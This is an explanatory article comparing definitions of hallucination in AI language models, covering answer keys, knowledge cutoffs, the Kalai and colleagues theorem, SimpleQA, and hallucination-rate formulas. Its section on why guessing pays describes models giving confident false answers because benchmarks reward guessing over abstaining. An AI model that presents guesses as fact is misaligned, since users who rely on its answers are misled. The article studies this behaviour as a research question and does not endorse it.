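# Defining hallucination in AI models: accuracy on a test or agreement with the world as it is now

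## What a model's answer can be checked against

Hallucination is the usual name for fluent output from an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is false or unsupported. For example, a chatbot may cite an article nobody wrote, or give a wrong date in the same tone as a correct one. Researchers disagree about what makes such output a hallucination. Some count any answer that a test marks wrong. Others count statements that conflict with the world as it is when the model answers, and still others count only statements that conflict with the model's training data or the text in its prompt. A citation of an article nobody wrote counts as a hallucination under all of these definitions. An answer that was true two years ago may count under one but not another, so the dispute is largely about which date's facts an answer should be checked against.

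### Weights, cutoffs and retrieval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which store what they learn in a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. After each round of predictions, they adjust the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. The model learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia, without anyone entering that fact, because many texts contain it and weights that reflect it predict those texts better. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) describes trained models as encoding vast amounts of information in billions of parameters, some of which they can't retrieve when they answer.

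The weights are far too small to hold a copy of the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they can hold by training small models on random strings of bits. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them, and the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper cites a recent model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. If the same figure holds at that size, which is larger than any the paper tested, the weights have room for about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter, but even by that estimate a 7-billion-parameter model can hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

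Models are most likely to lack rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models of known size on 1,400 factual questions, graded in seven steps from famous to obscure. The share of correct answers rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameter count. One of Li's informal test questions is about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at Li's university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the contest correctly but listed challenges that had never existed. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

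A model can lose facts it learned earlier in training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model on a set of factual questions every 20,000 training steps and found that it gained some facts and lost others as training went on. A statement can therefore appear in the training data but be missing from the weights. Checking an answer against the training data compares it with the texts, regardless of how much of them the model stored.

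A model's weights don't change after training unless its developers train it again. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and people keep using the model long after that date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. On the same page, Anthropic promises not to retire the model before June 2027, when its data will be more than sixteen months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a newer model. The cutoffs in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* run from August 2023 to January 2026, so two models from the same company can give different answers to the same question, each consistent with its own training data.

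Giving a model a single cutoff date is also a simplification. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's version each model predicted best. They call that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet these models predicted the 2019 versions of the articles best. Cheng and colleagues found two causes: new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies of earlier versions.

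*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates at which a model's answers suddenly get worse. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two such drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. Only the second fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the developers trained the model in phases, with sparser data for the later period. Asking a model for its cutoff is not much help either. Grok-4's results put its cutoff in late 2024, which agrees with the date its developer xAI declares, but when asked directly, Grok-4 gave November 2023.

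The usual remedy for old data is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents, for example by searching the web, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This gives the model newer text without changing its weights. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the system may not run a search when a question needs one, or the search may return only part of what matters. One question in their own tests could fail to trigger a search because it is about medicine and does not ask for the latest news. Using an indirect prompt, they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood calls for action. The answer relied on older, laxer American thresholds and left out that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

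### Four comparisons

A model's answer can be checked against four things. The first is the prompt, which includes the user's question, any document the user pastes in and anything that retrieval adds. The second is the training data. The third, if the question comes from a test, is the *answer key*, the list of answers that the test's writers fixed when they wrote it. The fourth is the world at the moment the model answers.

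The training data, the answer key and the world have different dates. The training data stops at the cutoff, though Cheng and colleagues found that the cutoff is blurred. An answer key is as old as its writers' last check, which may fall before the cutoff or long after it. The world's date is always today. The prompt has no fixed date, since it can contain a report from this morning or a letter from 1950. The comparisons also differ in who can make them. Anyone with the prompt can check an answer against it, but many developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to guess what it contains.

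*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far the verdicts can diverge. In December 2024, a user asks a model with a cutoff of September 2023 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers that they took place in Tokyo, from 23 July to 8 August 2021. That was correct as of the cutoff, but Paris had hosted the Games in the summer of 2024.

| Compared with | Date | Verdict on "Tokyo" |
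|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | None: it holds only the question | Neither supported nor contradicted |
| Training data | September 2023 | Consistent |
| An answer key from 2022 (invented) | 2022 | Right |
| An answer key from autumn 2024 (invented) | Autumn 2024 | Wrong |
| The world at the moment of answering | December 2024 | Wrong: the answer is Paris |

Bang and colleagues give no answer key for the question, so the two keys in the table are invented for comparison. They show that the same answer, given on the same day, can be marked right or wrong depending on when the test was written. A newer model that answered "Paris" would be marked wrong under the older key.

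Training texts from before September 2023 do mention the Paris Games, but as a future event, and they describe Tokyo as the last Games held. A model could in principle work out the right answer from the schedule if it had today's date, but the user's question does not include it.

The first row would change if the model used retrieval. Suppose a search adds a news report of the closing ceremony in Paris to the prompt, and the model still answers "Tokyo". The weights and the answer are the same, but the answer now contradicts the prompt.

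"Tokyo" is an *outdated answer*, one that was once true and no longer is. Bang and colleagues compare it with a model's answer that Cape Town hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Cape Town has never hosted them, and nothing in the training data or the prompt supports the claim, so this is an *invented answer*. Any sensible definition of hallucination has to cover the Cape Town answer, but it is harder to decide whether it should cover the Tokyo one.

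### How the word came to cover factual errors

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception with no external cause. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, therefore reject the term for language models. They argue that the models have no perception or experience, so the word suggests a mental life that nothing in how they work supports. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, list "hallucinating" among the terms with which companies misleadingly portray their systems as human-like.

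In computing, "hallucination" first had a positive sense. Computer vision researchers used it for software that fills in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a blurred image, as Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. The negative sense entered language research through machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed that many common designs of translation system could produce them. A translation has to match its source sentence, whether or not that sentence is true.

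Summaries complicated matters because they can add true information that is missing from the source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if that part was true. In one of their examples, a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never gives the year of the election. A machine summary added "2016", which was correct but still a hallucination under this definition. The journalist's own summary also added the year.

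Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one summary of the London article called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, though the article mentions him as a likely rival candidate. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the document does not contain, like the year. The researchers had trained annotators check five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, and most were extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept extrinsic additions that were true, since these could be harmless background knowledge, but over 90% of those in this 2020 study were false.

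Ji and colleagues extended the division to text generation in general, including dialogue, question answering and the description of data tables. They gave the standard definition of hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In their version, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The source depends on the task. For a summary, it is the article, and for a chatbot, it is the conversation so far or some supplied background text. For question answering, where there may be no document, Ji and colleagues found that researchers mostly took the source to be knowledge of the world.

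That last case became the usual one once people began asking chatbots questions without giving them a text to read. Bang and colleagues report that two much-cited 2023 surveys, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, widened the definition to include conflict with "verifiable real-world facts" or "established world knowledge". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), who want every test to specify the world it assumes, describe the same shift in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They write that much current work treats hallucination as fluent text that is factually wrong, often without stating which facts it contradicts.

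Bang and colleagues think the wider usage is a mistake. They keep the two older labels but attach them to different sources, so that an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the prompt and an extrinsic one with the training data. Neither label depends on whether the answer is true. In one of their examples, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but is still an intrinsic hallucination. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination on the wider usage because it is false in December 2024. Bang and colleagues hold that it is not one, since it agrees with both the prompt and the training data.

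## Hallucination as a wrong answer on a test

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to test a model on a list of questions, compare its replies with an answer key and count the mistakes. On the *accuracy-based definition*, a hallucination is an answer marked wrong against the key.

This definition is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Anyone with the answer key can apply it without access to the model's training data. It produces a score, so readers can compare models given the same test.

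Researchers usually define hallucination as some kind of falsehood, rather than as a wrong answer on a test, but they measure it against an answer key. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", but beside a table of test results it treats the error rate as the hallucination rate. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by OpenAI's Adam Kalai, defines a hallucination as any false information that a model outputs. Researchers can treat an answer marked wrong as false only as long as the answer key is correct.

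### Right, wrong and unanswered

OpenAI's own test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to the company's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), hired trainers browsed the web and wrote questions with answers. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that should not change over time. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the original answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

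A language model compares each reply with the answer key and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the key gives Wout Weghorst as the answer. "Virgil van Dijk" counts as incorrect. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, even if the model explicitly warns that it isn't sure. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. OpenAI's 2025 definition also includes answering "confidently", but this marking scheme doesn't measure confidence, so mistakes count as incorrect even when the model hedges.

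Most SimpleQA questions were included only if GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 got them wrong, so a model's error rate on the test is a poor guide to how often it errs in ordinary use. The answer key also contains mistakes. When a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, 2.8% had real problems, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradict each other, and OpenAI estimates the error in the whole set at about 3%. These mistakes hardly matter for a model that gets three quarters of the questions wrong, but OpenAI reports that some models now score near 100%, and many of their remaining "hallucinations" could be faults in the key.

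Because the marking has three grades, it gives three rates: accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate. OpenAI published all three for two of its small models:

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 75% | 26% |
| No answer (abstention) | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it answered nearly everything, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Even on the accuracy-based definition, then, accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model hallucinates unless the model never abstains.

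### Errors from error-free text

The best-known theory of why models give wrong answers comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. As an opening example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. The same four researchers published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

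"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods but doesn't try to settle the borderline cases. It takes any set of outputs that count as errors and examines how often a model will produce one. Its main idea is that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also state false ones.

Kalai and colleagues start with the set of all plausible texts, for example every statement of the form "Mia was born on 4 January". The valid texts make up the set V and the errors make up the set E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which they assume contains no errors, so p gives E a probability of zero. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ is in E.

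Then comes a sorting task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half the texts to be sorted come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the sorter: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of texts that end up in the wrong pile is err_iiv. The theorem links the two rates:

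err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those same texts.

Suppose the plausible texts are the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and the model has learned nothing about that person and gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It classifies the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true date makes up half the sorting task, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

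If the model instead always replies "I don't know", and that reply counts as valid, it never errs. It is no better at picking out the true date, and err_iiv is still 1/2. But the model now puts all its probability on a reply that, in this example, never occurs in the training text, so δ rises to 1. The theorem still holds because its lower limit on the error rate falls below zero, which any error rate satisfies. So a model that can't tell true from false can avoid errors only by departing from the distribution it was trained to copy.

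The proof of the theorem treats errors that the sorter wrongly accepts separately from valid texts that it wrongly rejects. Each wrongly accepted error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the sorting task and more than 1/|E| in the model's own output, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For the wrongly rejected valid texts, the proof uses the total probability below the threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability there as the training text does. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must fall on errors.

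The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, keeps it small. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. They reprint charts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matches its success rate after pretraining. Because later training can make the two diverge, they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that it follows from pretraining, and that a finished model could avoid it by abstaining.

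### Facts that appear once

The theorem doesn't determine which facts a model will fail to distinguish from errors. A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new words, but it can't work out a birthday it has never come across, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are with a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist nets birds and finds that a fifth of the catch are the only ones of their species. By Turing's method, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species the naturalist hasn't caught yet. In the same way, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

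The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* concerns questions that the training data never answers, not facts that a model saw once and forgot. Since the model can't depend on those answers, they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no method of sorting right answers from wrong ones can beat chance on them. The supplement also describes a procedure that memorises every fact it has seen, guesses on the rest and stays perfectly calibrated. Its error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so that share is roughly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting.

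The figure of about 20% leaves out some corrections. The full lower limit is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the term in N is about 12 percentage points, which would cut 20% to about 8%. With a hundred million, it is about 1.5 points. The setting is also artificial, because every answer is random and independent of the others, and there is only one way to write it.

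Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship, but they concede that the relationship doesn't explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, in catalogues, on personal web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may invent references because neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

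Letter counting is another exception. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. No fact was missing from the training data, and many people would call the mistake a miscount, but it is a hallucination under the accuracy-based definition.

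### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that some remain because tests reward guessing. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer.

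Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, among them GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could give an honest "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose data, designs and finished models, so a method that makes a model more cautious appears to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different marking schemes to see whether hallucination rose or fell, so this half of their argument relies on the arithmetic and the survey of benchmarks.

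Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The test-writer picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) If a model is 50% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain. At 75% the expected score is exactly 0, and at 90% it is +0.6. In general, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. When t = 0 there is no penalty, as on an ordinary test.

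Penalties for wrong answers are old, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test-taker must be told the penalty. The *Nature* version calls a question that includes its marking scheme an *open rubric*, and it reports an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used a simple method to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

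When the questions came with no marking scheme, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points, but it also removed many errors. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to about 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions came with a rule that a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the check raised every model's score.

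Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's score under that marking was 0.05 without the penalty stated in the question and 0.18 with it, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But all four models stayed overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points their unaided scores were negative, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues report that open rubrics helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than the others, because a model told to guess can't use a method that makes it abstain, and the researchers instead used one that picks the better of the two answers.

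They also reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Without added instructions, o4-mini was more accurate, 20.6% to 16.0%. When they added an instruction saying that only right answers counted and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, 21.8% to 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Under the accuracy-based definition, the added instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's hallucinations, so the hallucination rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

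Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to real use. Their marking also does not account for an answer such as "I would guess 1984", which gives a specific date while warning the reader that it may be wrong.

### A rate of what?

Researchers who agree on which answers are wrong can still divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to software libraries. The firm reports three numbers for each model, including accuracy and an index. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The index gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a threshold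 of 50%. At launch, Grok 4 led on accuracy and Claude 4.1 Opus led on the index.

The remaining number is the hallucination rate, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best one. It leaves the right answers out of the total. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, gives the formula as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

One way to measure hallucination is to take only the questions the model failed to get right and calculate how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This is a sensible measure, but it is not the chance that a user receives a wrong answer.

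A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the firm had measured, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions the model didn't get right, so about 24% of all its replies were wrong. This fits its index score of 43 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, since 67 minus 24 is 43.

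The same calculation gives very different results for three models. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from a different test from the other two, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

| Model and test | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 26% | 54% | 33% |
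| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 24% | 25% | 73% |

To calculate a "rate of hallucination", OpenAI divides wrong answers by the total in the first column of figures, and Artificial Analysis divides them by the total in the last. Readers sometimes confuse the two rates. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described Artificial Analysis's rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but it gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of all the questions.

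Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can also rise while the number of wrong answers barely changes. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had a hallucination rate 9 points higher, but wrong answers rose only from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. Fable 5.1 also gave more right answers, and the two models' index scores were level.

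MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same version of the test, 1%. Even a model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and an index score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is far above the lowest, the 4% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Whether Fable 5.2 hallucinates a lot depends on whether its wrong answers are measured as a share of all its replies or only of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

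### Steady errors and errors that depend on the wording

A test normally phrases each question only one way. Some wrong answers would persist however the question was phrased, while others would disappear with a small change in wording. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this variation prompt multiplicity. They found inconsistency of over 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test for hallucination in medicine. They also found that methods meant to detect hallucinations actually detect inconsistency, so these methods would miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

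In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) base their definition on this difference. They ask a model a question, and if the answer is wrong, they ask again with different wording, instructions and settings for how randomly the model picks its words, without adding hints. If any variant produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*, a term that comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every variant fails, the error is a *confabulation*, unless the model expresses doubt under at least one of them, in which case Kim and colleagues count it as expressed uncertainty and not as hallucination.

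They tried this on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from SimpleQA and an older quiz set, TriviaQA. Of the models' wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if unsure, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the steady errors were therefore on questions where the models would express uncertainty if invited to, which fits Kalai and colleagues' view that models guess because nothing discourages it.

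The two kinds of error also differ in which methods correct them. Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and no more than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. So two models with the same error rate may need different methods, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

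An error counts as a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation if the model answers even one variant of the question correctly. Kim and colleagues note that trying more variants can therefore turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly under only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama under 13%. Some of those correct answers could be luck where a question has few plausible answers, so the 62% may overstate how much the models knew.

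Few researchers make these distinctions in their own work. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, all but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so.

### The date of the key

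Kim and colleagues' measure still uses an answer key to determine which answers are wrong, as does every other measure in this section. None of these measures includes a date. In Kalai and colleagues' notation, a text belongs to either V (valid) or E (error), and its classification doesn't change over time.

This causes little trouble for SimpleQA, because OpenAI tried to exclude every *time-sensitive question*, one whose correct answer can change as the world changes. Excluding these questions keeps the answer key from going out of date, but it also means the test can't measure how a model handles them. When a test does include them, its answer key becomes less accurate over time, and a later section covers how this affects scores.

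The Tokyo answer, by contrast, moved from V to E once Paris had held the Games. Rewording the question is unlikely to help a model whose training data ends in 2023, so under Kim and colleagues' test "Tokyo" would probably count as a confabulation, as would "Cape Town". They name missing current information as one cause of confabulation.

The missing date also affects the theorem. Kalai and colleagues mention a rival definition of hallucination, output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. They say their lower limit covers it too, because they assume error-free training text, and a false statement can't be grounded in text that is entirely true. But text that was entirely true in September 2023 contains statements that were false a year later. If we judge the text by the later date, the assumption fails, and "Tokyo" is an error even though it is fully grounded in the training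 data.

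## Hallucination as conflict with the world as it is now

Under the *current-reality definition*, a claim c made at time t is a hallucination if c is false of the world at t. It doesn't matter when the training data ended or when someone wrote the answer key. "Tokyo" was a correct answer to the Olympics question in September 2023, but by December 2024 it was a hallucination.

A claim here is a single statement that is true or false on its own, and one answer can contain several. Suppose a model says in December 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo and that the Tokyo Games ran from 23 July to 8 August 2021. The first claim is false, but the second is true because the world at t includes its past. Forecasts, fiction and disputed matters need separate treatment because some of them have no settled truth at t.

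To cover all hallucinations, the definition needs "if and only if" in place of "if". It then excludes invented claims that happen to be true, such as a correct guess at someone's birthday by a model that has never come across it.

### Definition, type or cause

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, come closest to adopting this definition. They wrote 600 questions, many with answers that change, such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game prize. In their strict marking, they check whether every claim in a reply is "factual and up-to-date (i.e., no hallucination)". Taken literally, this makes any outdated claim a hallucination.

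They don't use "hallucination" consistently, though. In relaxed marking, they judge mainly the primary answer and tolerate minor "hallucinated or outdated information" in the rest of the reply, as if hallucinated and outdated information were different things. They also suggest measuring hallucination by the gap between a model's relaxed and strict scores, but a reply whose main answer is out of date, like "Tokyo", fails both kinds of marking and so adds nothing to the gap.

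Other researchers treat outdated answers as one type of hallucination among several. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on factual errors and divide them into six types, including wrong names or dates, incomplete lists and claims that nobody can verify. Another type is *outdatedness hallucination*, in which a model gives information that was once correct but is out of date by the time it answers. In their example, a model trained on text from before 2021 names Donald Trump as the current president of the United States. Joe Biden was president when they published the paper in January 2024.

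Their other example fits the definition badly. A model is asked which team wins the 2022 World Cup and describes France's 4–2 victory in the 2018 final. France did not win in 2022, so this answer was never correct. "France won the latest World Cup" was once correct, but the answer to a question that names the year can't go out of date in this way.

A later revision of *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the same six types and defines outdatedness hallucination in almost the same way. It also names old training data as a source of hallucination, so it treats outdatedness as both a type and a cause. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) mentions a taxonomy by Cossio with a similar-sounding type, "temporal disorientation".

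Some surveys mention outdated knowledge only as a cause of hallucination, which leaves it less clear whether the outdated answer itself counts as one. A model with old data may repeat the old answer or make up a new one. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to mean the made-up answer when it warns that a model with a 2023 cutoff will "confidently hallucinate answers about 2025 events", since it describes such a model as covering a gap in its knowledge. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions both outcomes and defines factual hallucination as output that diverges from real-world facts, so by that definition the repeated old answer counts too.

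The broadest definitions do not specify a date for the facts. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe a discrepancy with "verifiable real-world facts", and Alansari and Luqman write of content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Both definitions are most naturally read as referring to today's facts, which would make the Tokyo answer a hallucination, but they could also refer to the facts at the model's cutoff.

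Even researchers who count outdated answers as hallucinations may not detect them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 split each reply into factual statements and label each one true, false or unknown, and they counted only the false ones as hallucinations. GPT-4's training data also has a cutoff, so it could label an outdated statement true if the statement agrees with that data. Its labels matched those of human annotators 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject, but these rates cover all kinds of statements and are little evidence of how well GPT-4 labels outdated ones.

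### The argument from harm

Why should an outdated answer count at all? The case for counting it runs roughly as follows:

1. A question in the present tense asks how things are when the user asks it.
2. An answer with no date or other qualification presents itself as true at that moment.
3. A false answer harms the user who relies on it because it is false, wherever the falsehood came from.
4. So every claim that is false when the model makes it is a hallucination.

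Present-tense questions usually ask about the present, but context can change the date they refer to. Someone who pastes in a company's 2019 annual report and asks who the chief executive is may well want the 2019 name. Someone who asks in June whether they can vote by mail wants the rules that will apply in November. These exceptions do little to weaken the argument, because they affect which claim the model makes, and that claim can still be false when the model makes it.

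It is less obvious that an unqualified answer should be read as a claim about the world now. Readers of a printed encyclopedia allow for its age, and perhaps chatbot users should read every answer as if it included the words "according to my training data". But a chatbot's reply usually has no date, unlike an encyclopedia, and a model can misstate its own cutoff when asked, as the tests of Grok-4 showed. A user who doesn't know that a reply rests on old data has no reason to discount it. This reading is even less plausible when the chatbot can search the web, because users can reasonably expect it to look up what has changed.

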